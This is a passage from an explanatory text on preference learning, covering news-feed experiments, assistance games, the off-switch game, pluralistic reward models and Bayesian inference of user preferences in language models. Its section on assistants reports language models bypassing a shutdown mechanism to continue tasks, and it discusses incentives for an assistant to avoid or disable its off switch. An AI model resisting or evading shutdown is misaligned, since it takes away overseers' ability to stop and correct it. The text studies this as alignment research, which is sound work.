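A later study of young adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), found a larger gap between what people chose and what engagement favoured. The news feeds that participants arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds contained about as much material from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed, which conflicts with the Twitter result. The samples may explain this conflict, since 30% of the people interviewed in the later study were political independents. It is still unclear whether ranking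 by stated preferences narrows what people see.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

The Twitter users judged tweets that an existing system had picked. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) instead built recommenders for actual and ideal preferences and compared their effects. They asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

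In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants received the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. The table compares the first two groups and includes only the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
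|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article whatever they chose, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. Participants were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service that targeted ideal preferences. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random ones on every measure, so even a system that follows people's actual inclinations learns something useful about them.

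The experiment covered one article in one sitting and did not measure whether anyone's life improved. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal. People may report that an article like the finance tips did them good because that kind of article is supposed to.

### Live tests of other signals

A platform can't survey every viewer about every video, so it has to predict the answers from behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main ranking system's predictions, and its score becomes another input to the ranking. Meta's earlier rules were right 48.3% of the time when they identified a video as matching someone's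 interests, compared with 63.2% for the new model.

In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Engagement and stated satisfaction improved together, as they can in the model of two selves when better content replaces worse. The company reported these figures itself and gave no margins of error. We should also expect a system trained on a survey to do well on that survey.

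In *Retentive Relevance*, other Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked viewers in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers predicted next-day visits better than likes and similar signals did, and better than answers to two other survey questions. In a 14-day live test, a ranking that used predicted answers increased both engagement and return visits.

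In the model of two selves, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so an intention to return should reflect the user's utility more closely than the length of a visit does. That argument fails if people return out of habit. Bakhshi and colleagues set out to predict return visits and did not test whether users were glad, on reflection, that they had returned.

For six months around the 2024 American election, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives, applied through a browser extension, favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes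 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. A ranking that relies less on engagement is therefore not necessarily better for users. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably diluted every effect.

### Value as a hidden variable

Some behaviours are stronger evidence of value than others. People may reply to a post because it angers them, or click on it to find out what it is. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V that influences many behaviours. They then estimated P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values an item given everything she did with it.

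Behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values, as the earlier result on planners and rewards showed, so the method needs an outside assumption. The designer must name one behaviour, called the anchor, whose relation to value is already known. Milli and colleagues applied the method to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users, and chose the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value:

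P(V = 1 | pressed) = 0.

The inference relies heavily on two further assumptions about the button. It must provide information about value whatever else the user did, and a press must mean the same thing whether or not she first opened the notification.

A simplified example shows how the anchor lets us interpret a click. Suppose users press the button on 1% of notifications, and half of all notifications are worthless to them. Since they never press it on a notification they value, they must press it on 2% of the worthless ones. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they click, then 1.4/2 = 70% of clicked notifications must be worthless, compared with 50% of all notifications, so a click would be evidence that a notification is worthless.

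But people often click on a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. If they press the button on 4% of the worthless notifications they have clicked, only 1.4/4 = 35% of clicked notifications are worthless, and the probability that a user values a notification she clicks rises from 0.30 to 0.65. The results on real data were similar. The model's estimate of this probability was 0.316 without a link from clicking to the button and 0.652 with it. A reply raised the estimate to 0.932.

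Milli and colleagues estimated how often people click on worthless notifications from those that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that none of these had any value. This is a strong assumption, and they call this step heuristic. They also added the link after the first results looked unreasonable, so the sensible order of the final results is only weak evidence that the model measures value. They recommended comparing the estimates with survey answers and checking whether more users quit after a platform adopts the estimates, but left those tests for later.

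The anchor may also miss the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because someone who impulsively goes straight to the next video never stops to press a button.

### When recommendations shape the evidence

A platform's records of what a user clicks on depend on what it chose to show her. Suppose a viewer likes cooking and travel videos equally and clicks on half of each kind. A system shows her ten of each, and by chance she clicks on six cooking videos and four travel videos. If it then shows her only cooking videos, her click rate for those will settle near 50%, but the system's estimate for travel will stay at 40%. After 1,000 more cooking videos, the record will contain about 506 clicks on cooking and four on travel. The system can correct this error through exploration, which here means showing her more travel videos.

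Exploration doesn't solve the problem if watching changes her tastes. Suppose a year of cooking videos makes her fonder of them, and her click rate rises to 60%. The system's early guess is now correct, but her record can't show whether she already had this preference or developed it by watching what the system chose. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar viewers to different feeds and later offer them all the same choices.

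This example is only arithmetic, so it doesn't show how much feeds change real tastes. The model of two selves can't show this either, because it treats users' tastes as fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues mention evidence that habits may play a major role in overuse, and they suggest adding habits to the model.

Field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues found a very small effect. We can't infer from either result how much a feed changes what people like to watch.

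Feedback also complicates comparisons between feeds. In the Twitter audit, the chronological feed came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, but the engagement ranking had influenced those choices by deciding which accounts they saw. The ranking may also have taught people to write the kind of tweet it rewards. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that reorders tweets by users' stated values, but all the tweets come from Twitter's engagement feed. Such studies can show what happens when a new rule reorders existing material, but not what people would write or whom they would follow if a whole platform adopted the rule.

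The same problem affects the hidden-variable method. Milli, Belli and Hardt warned that if an algorithm has long been optimized for clicks, people may click more on its recommendations for reasons unrelated to value. Comparing those recommendations with random notifications would then give the wrong answer.

### Errors in what people say they want

Defenders of engagement data can fairly reply that surveys are biased too. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) assumes that questionnaire answers directly reflect a user's true satisfaction, but the evidence for this is mixed. People who answer may differ from people who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in age, region and past activity, but such weights can't correct for people who skip the question because they disliked the video, which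 was also the problem with song ratings.

A platform's choice of question also affects what it will recommend. Bakhshi and colleagues compared their question about returning with one about interests and one about whether the video was worth the viewer's time. People's average answers to those two questions for a type of content correlated at only 0.58 and 0.63 with their answers about returning.

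The method of asking also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. With a structured manual method, the figures were 33% and 28%, which is not a significant difference.

Each measure is informative about something different:

| Measure | What it can show | What can distort it |
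|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | What attracts and holds attention | Impulse, or content that takes longer than it should |
| Return visits | Whether people choose to come back | Habit, or a lack of alternatives |
| Ratings of single items | How people judge what they have just seen | Who answers, fatigue and the wording of the question |
| Ideal preferences | What people would like to want | A wish to look good, or too little weight on enjoyment |
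| Random assignment to feeds | What a feed causes | Small effects, short trials and people who drop out |

Even honest answers can leave the user's utility unclear. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people's enjoyment ratings were 0.50 points higher for the actual-preference articles, while their ratings of feeling better off were 0.71 points higher for the ideal-preference articles. If utility is a weighted sum of the two ratings, the ideal-preference articles are better on average for anyone who gives feeling better off more than 0.50/0.71 = 0.70 times as much weight as enjoyment. The ratings don't determine that weight, so a recommender should ask about it only if the plausible weights lie on both sides of 0.70.

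## Assistants and language models that infer what the user wants

A film recommender that misjudges a viewer can spoil her evening, but she can close the app. An assistant that sends emails, spends money or controls a machine can do more harm before anyone notices. It may also have an incentive to prevent its user from turning it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A program that maximises a fixed utility function will usually score lower by that function if someone interrupts it, so avoiding interruption can be part of its best plan even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

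*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which a language model works through several tasks and learns that starting the next one will lead to its shutdown. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism and continued with the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The test is evidence that language models sometimes resist shutdown, but not that Russell's reasoning explains it, because it isn't clear that these models were maximising anything.

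In 2016, Russell and several colleagues at Berkeley proposed a remedy in which the assistant maximises the user's utility while remaining uncertain what that utility is. The assistant would then treat an attempt to stop it as evidence about what she wants.

### Assistance games

An assistant could use inverse reinforcement learning to watch a person, infer her reward function and then maximise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in this approach. First, if she likes coffee in the morning, an assistant that adopted her reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, the method assumes that she behaves as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

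They therefore modelled the situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant each choose an action at every step, and the two actions together affect the chances of what happens next. Both players then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the current state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences. She knows θ. The assistant starts with only a prior over it. Because the assistant's reward is always hers, it gains by learning what she wants and she gains by teaching it.

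Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of strategies exists in which the assistant's behaviour depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ. They also showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, a POMDP like the one Boutilier used for elicitation. POMDPs are still hard to solve, but far easier than general games in which several players hold private information.

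In one example, a person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the assistant, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. The assistant infers that θ is above 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. They are worth 46.8 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each, the assistant would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each. She would have lost 0.04 on her own items and gained 3.2 on the assistant's.

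A user who understands her assistant has good reason to act differently than she would without it, and a program may misread her if it assumes she is always just trying to do the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this behavior. Their best pair of strategies also requires both players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which a real user and a new assistant can't do.

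### When an assistant gains by letting the user stop it

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), models a small version of this problem. The assistant can take an action at once, switch itself off, or tell the user its plan and let her decide whether to stop it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and stopping is worth 0. She knows which value the action has, but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

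| Assistant's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a user who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a user who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a user who never errs is worth 6, and acting is worth 2. The difference of 4 is the value of information, calculated as in the prenatal program, with the user's decision as the answer. If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so it is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time.

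The average value of 2 isn't enough to plan with, because the assistant can still learn from her decision. If it treated that decision as a random event, like lightning striking the switch, it would ignore its only chance to learn. With an even chance of shutdown, deferring would then be worth 1, and the assistant would do better by acting.

The 40% limit comes from the assistant's own uncertainty. If p is the probability that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring beats acting when

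e < 1 − p.

If the stakes are equal on both sides, an assistant that would otherwise act should defer when the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.95, it should defer only to a user who errs less than 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a user who follows the noisy-choice rule and so errs more often when less is at stake. If β is 0.2 in the form of the rule used earlier, she errs about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and deferring is worth 4.8. If it is worth only 1 or −1, she errs 45% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.15 and acting is worth 0.2, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. When the assistant's beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

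σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrides the assistant's best guess).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she intervened at random.

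### An assistant that is sure and wrong

All of this depends on what the assistant believes. Suppose it puts the probability of +10 at 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.6, and the user errs 10% of the time. It calculates an average of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. The true averages are 2 and 5, so acting loses her an average of 3. If she tried to stop the assistant, it would use Bayes' rule to lower its probability of +10 only to 0.68, and would still think the action was probably good for her. With the correct prior, her objection would have lowered the probability from 0.6 to 0.14.

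An assistant can become certain through learning as well as through a bad prior. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the benefit of deferring shrinks towards zero. This is harmless if the assistant is right, but if its model of how people choose is wrong, more data can make it confident in a wrong conclusion, as in the booking form example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model for later work. They also noted that an assistant with other ways of learning about the user may do better by disabling the switch, learning what it can and then deciding.

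A designer also can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied its uncertainty in simulations, the average benefit to the user was greatest at the level that correct Bayesian updating would give. With more uncertainty than that, the assistant deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Some users shouldn't have an off switch at all, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car.

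Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game with an assistant that learns from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, a user with a randomly drawn utility function gave 30 noisy comparisons. The assistant then acted, did nothing or deferred. It never deferred when it kept only a point estimate of her utility function. It sometimes deferred when it computed a posterior by any of three methods, and results differed little among the three. They conclude that designers shouldn't estimate users' utilities with models that give only point predictions.

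The point-estimate result follows almost directly from the set-up. An assistant that is certain which option is better, and knows that the user sometimes errs, can only do worse by consulting her. If consulting her takes her time, it does worse even when she never errs. A designer could still add a rule that the assistant must ask before spending money, but that rule would not follow from the user's estimated utilities.

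The user may also know something the assistant doesn't, or believe something false. Benavoli and colleagues discuss an objection by Garber and colleagues, who showed that the guarantees can fail when the user and the assistant hold different beliefs about the world. A user might cancel a flight because she thinks the airport is closed. An assistant that knows it is open would count the cancellation as a mistake, even if it knew exactly what she wanted. Benavoli and colleagues accept the point and leave a solution to future work.

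### Choices between things a person can't compare

So far we have assumed that the user has a single utility function and sometimes misjudges it. Benavoli and colleagues argue that many apparent mistakes occur instead because people have several concerns and no settled way of trading them off. Their preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good.

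Suppose a traveller cares about rest and about seeing her family. A week in the mountains scores 0.9 for rest and 0.2 for family, and a week at her parents' house scores 0.3 and 0.8. If she has to choose, she gives rest a weight w and family a weight 1 − w, and she picks the mountains whenever w is above 0.5. The weight varies with her mood. If it averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the mountains 69% of the time. But she would never prefer a second mountain week that scores 0.8 for rest and 0.1 for family to the first one, because it is worse on both counts.

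An assistant that fits a single utility function to these choices will conclude that she prefers the mountains and chooses wrongly 31% of the time. If it is certain of that preference, it will book the mountains without asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this happens generally. A person who makes no errors of judgement looks error-prone when forced to choose between options she can't compare, and an assistant without uncertainty then never defers to her. The researchers call the usual way of training chatbots flawed from the start because it makes people pick one of two answers.

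One proposed remedy is to let people reply that they can't compare two options. The assistant then learns a separate utility function for each concern and ranks one option above another only when the separate functions justify the ranking, for example when the first option is better on every concern. Under this rule, deferring to a user who doesn't make mistakes is never dominated, meaning that no other choice is better for her on every concern.

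That guarantee is weaker than it looks, because booking the mountains is better for rest and so isn't dominated either. The rule therefore permits the assistant to ask but doesn't require it to. An assistant that asked about every trade-off would be tiresome, because most real choices involve one. An assistant with complete preferences can also have reason to defer. If it assumes that she will know w on the day and it won't, deferring is worth about 0.02 more than always booking the mountains. The remaining disagreement is whether her changing weights reflect good reasons or noise, and her choices alone aren't enough to tell. I find the case for letting people decline a comparison stronger than the case that safety requires it.

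Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown differently, since a user's instruction to shut down should take priority over the assistant's other work, however valuable that work is. Suppose designers add a bonus of 25 for obeying a shutdown instruction. It outweighs two tasks worth 10 each but not three. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks, while an infinite one makes all obedient plans equally good, so the assistant can't choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues propose comparing plans by obedience first and by usefulness only when obedience is equal. This ordering suits a clear instruction such as "shut down", but it is harder to apply to a rule against killing people, since even driving carries some risk of a fatal accident. They haven't yet worked out how to build the ordering into a real system.

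### One score for everybody

A chatbot's developers can't ask each user about every reply in advance, so they usually show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers and train a reward model, a network that scores replies so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard reward model assumes that people follow the noisy-choice rule, with scores in place of utilities and β set to 1. The rule doesn't depend on who is choosing, so if type A users always prefer one reply and type B users always prefer the other, the model treats the disagreement as random error by a single imaginary person.

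In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's comparison of two replies but is missing from the model's input, such as the person's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it on a ballot.

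The earlier example with three actions shows what can go wrong. Suppose the actions are a short, a medium and a long reply, and that 60% of the comparisons come from type A users and 40% from type B users. Neither type makes mistakes. The short reply is worth 1 to type A users and 0 to type B users, the long reply is worth 0 to type A and 1 to type B, and the medium reply is worth 0.7 to both.

| Reply | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
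|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Long | 0.4 | 40% | −0.27 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 50% | 0 |

The reward model ranks the short reply first, although the medium reply has the highest average utility. The short reply wins 60% of its comparisons because type A users outnumber type B users, and the comparisons don't record how much worse off type B users would be with it.

More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. Suppose the medium reply were worth only 0.1 to a B. A B would still rank it between the other two, so every comparison would come out the same way, but the medium reply's average utility would fall to 0.46 and the short reply would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. Asking people for their utilities directly and fitting the average would work if people could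 give the numbers on a common scale.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about it is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the rest. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, yet the information loses 80% of its comparisons with other content, so the reward model scores it lower.

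A reward model trained on pooled choices ranks replies by average utility if each person's utility for a reply is the average plus an independent error, and the errors follow the same well-behaved distribution for all replies. Disagreements that come from differences in income, politics or taste don't fit this pattern.

Borda count also lets users gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three replies, the pooled model picks the short one, which is worth nothing to a type B user. If every type B user pretended to prefer the medium reply to the long one, the medium reply would win all its comparisons with the long reply and 40% of those with the short reply, which would raise its average to 70% and put it first. In an assistance game with one user, she does best by being honest because the assistant has no other user's preferences to weigh.

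### Recording the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores for each reply instead of one score. In one version, each reply has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring reply a to reply b is

Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it wouldn't disappear with unlimited data. A posterior over one user's utilities is different in this respect, because it narrows as she answers questions.

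The researchers tested the idea on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half which was less harmful. The researchers hid the purpose of each comparison from the model. They then collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

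| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its low scores | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its low scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

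Keeping a distribution of scores for each reply didn't help while the researchers still ranked replies by their average scores. Results improved when they ranked each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises replies that do well in one group of comparisons and badly in the other. The distributions also showed when the training data mixed the two kinds of comparison. The mean-and-spread model's average scores accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when it was trained on one kind, but only 53% when it was trained on both.

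The experiment used reward models from 2023 and scored prepared pairs of answers rather than training a chatbot. Caution also has a deeper problem, because worst cases depend on where each group's zero lies, which we can't learn from comparisons. The college example sets the value of withholding information about the grant at 0 for everyone, so the 1% rule would compare 0 with −1 and withhold it. We could equally say that poorer students get 0 with the information and −20 without it. Their preferences would be the same, but the rule would now compare −20 with −1 and provide the information. Comparing averages would give the same result wherever each group's zero lies.

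### Weights for each user

Even a perfect description of how users disagree doesn't tell an assistant which kind of user it is serving. Since 2024, several groups have therefore built personal reward models. A common form gives each user u a list of weights on components that all users share:

r_u(y) = Σ_k w_uk · f_k(y).

Each f_k scores reply y on one component, such as brevity. The program learns the components from many people's comparisons and can then estimate a new user's weights from only a few of her own. This is matrix factorisation again, with comparisons in place of star ratings. The components are also computed from the text, so the model can score a reply nobody has seen before.

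In the example with three replies, suppose the components are brevity and detail. The short reply scores 1 and 0 on them, the long reply 0 and 1, and the medium reply 0.7 and 0.7. Type A users have weights of 1 and 0, and type B users 0 and 1. A new user is type A with probability 0.6, so her mean weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With those weights, the medium reply scores 0.7 and correctly comes first. With the most probable weights, 1 and 0, the short reply would come first.

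The score is a sum of weights times components, so the mean weights are enough to choose the best reply for the user now, as with mean utilities. The full posterior over the weights would matter only for deciding whether to ask her something first. If the reward depends on her description in a more complicated way, averaging over the posterior can lead to a different reply than using the mean.

Two existing methods can use uncertainty about the user to choose what to ask her. Variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns her comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden description of her. The spread of that distribution can guide which comparisons to request next. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues' 2025 reward factorisation method uses the weighted sum above. It chooses questions by how uncertain the weights are, but fits its replies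 to a single estimate of them.

The problem of scale remains even with personal weights. Users who answer consistently get larger weights than careless users with the same tastes, so the program's starting point for new users, an average of these weights, leans towards the tastes of consistent users.

### Can a language model infer preferences from choices?

A chatbot can also learn a user's preferences from the conversation, without a separate reward model, but it first has to use what she has already said. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models followed a preference that a user had stated 70 turns earlier, so they didn't have to infer it. Six models, most of them from 2024 (Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models), did so only 10–17% of the time on average. With a reminder, Sonnet followed the preference 99% of the time and Haiku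 92%, so the models were able to apply it but mostly failed to do so unprompted.

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a test of inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, describe the task and examine the resulting models more closely. In each of five rounds, a model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the simulated user wanted. Her utility for a flight is

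U = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄,

where the x's describe the flight and each weight θ is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. She always wants the flight with the highest utility, and her weights stay the same throughout.

If a flight-booking assistant represents the user's preferences as four weights with five possible values each, there are only 625 combinations, and an ordinary program can apply Bayes' rule to them exactly. Suppose one flight is cheaper by one unit, another is faster by one unit, and the user picks the faster one. Of the 25 combinations of weights on cheapness and speed, ten fit her choice, ten contradict it and five make the flights equally good. The program recommends the flight with the highest average utility under its current posterior. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without special training often use simple rules instead,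 such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues gave models further training in two ways. In the first, which they called Bayesian teaching, a model learned to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including those that turned out wrong. In the second, a model learned to name the flight the user actually wanted. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the two methods mainly for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that Google released in 2024.

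| Result for Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian teaching | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 69% |
| When it disagreed, probability it gave to the assistant's second choice | 52% | 48% |
| When it disagreed, probability it gave to the assistant's last choice | 17% | 26% |
| Correlation of its uncertainty with the assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Before this training, the model agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. Training on the assistant's recommendations works better than training on the user's true choices, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong. In the early rounds, the user's true choice often depends on weights she hasn't yet revealed, so it can't be predicted from the conversation. The assistant's recommendation is the best response to what she has revealed.

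Scoring versions by their agreement with the assistant also favours the one trained to copy it. Learning from true choices shows which flight is most likely to be the user's favourite, but that flight doesn't always have the highest expected utility. In the example with three replies, the short one is most likely to be the favourite, while the medium one is best on average.

A model could copy good recommendations without representing anything about the user. To check for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the Bayesian assistant's beliefs from the model's internal activity. From about layer 15 of 42 onwards, the probes recovered those beliefs fairly well after Bayesian teaching, less well after training on true choices, and hardly at all before either kind of training. When the researchers altered the Bayesian-taught model's activity to insert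 a particular belief about the user, its recommendations partly changed to match. Transferring its beliefs into the version trained on true choices improved that version's recommendations, but not to the same standard. That version therefore had poorer beliefs and also made less use of them.

This is decent evidence that a small language model can learn to keep something like a posterior and act on it. But the users were simple, with fixed weights on four known features and no hidden concerns, and in the standard test they never chose by mistake. When three of a user's choices were random, both versions agreed with the assistant less often. Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carries over to new domains, though the results for Gemma 2 don't show how well the much larger models of 2026 infer preferences without such training.

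### Asking or guessing

The flight task requires a recommendation in every round, so it can't test whether a model can decide when to ask a question. To ask well, a model must update its beliefs properly in response to the answers. The usual method is to keep earlier questions and answers in the prompt and rely on the model to use them. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that this often fails because the beliefs the model expresses are inconsistent with what the user has already told it. For example, a travel assistant might be told that a user won't take night flights and still treat a night flight as a likely favourite. *BED-LLM* therefore derives the model's beliefs by a separate procedure and bases its questions on Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the observations expected to be most informative.

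An informative question isn't always worth asking, as the film recommenders showed. The off-switch calculation also applies to an assistant that can either book a trip or check with the user first. Suppose the user always judges the booking correctly, but each interruption lowers her utility by 1. If the booking is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, checking first has an expected utility of 5 and booking at once has 2. An assistant that wrongly puts the probability at 0.95 calculates 8.5 for checking and 9 for booking, so it books without checking. If the probability really is 0.95, booking at once is the better choice, and an assistant that always checks wastes her time.

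How often an assistant asks questions is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A better test would mix cases where the answer would change the action with cases where it wouldn't, and score the user's final utility minus the trouble of answering. It would also have to check the assistant's confidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models assigned a higher probability to the recommended flight than the Bayesian assistant did. That comparison depends on the value of β they chose for the Bayesian assistant, so it doesn't prove that the models were overconfident about what the user wanted. But an overconfident assistant would ask too little, however good its best guesses were.
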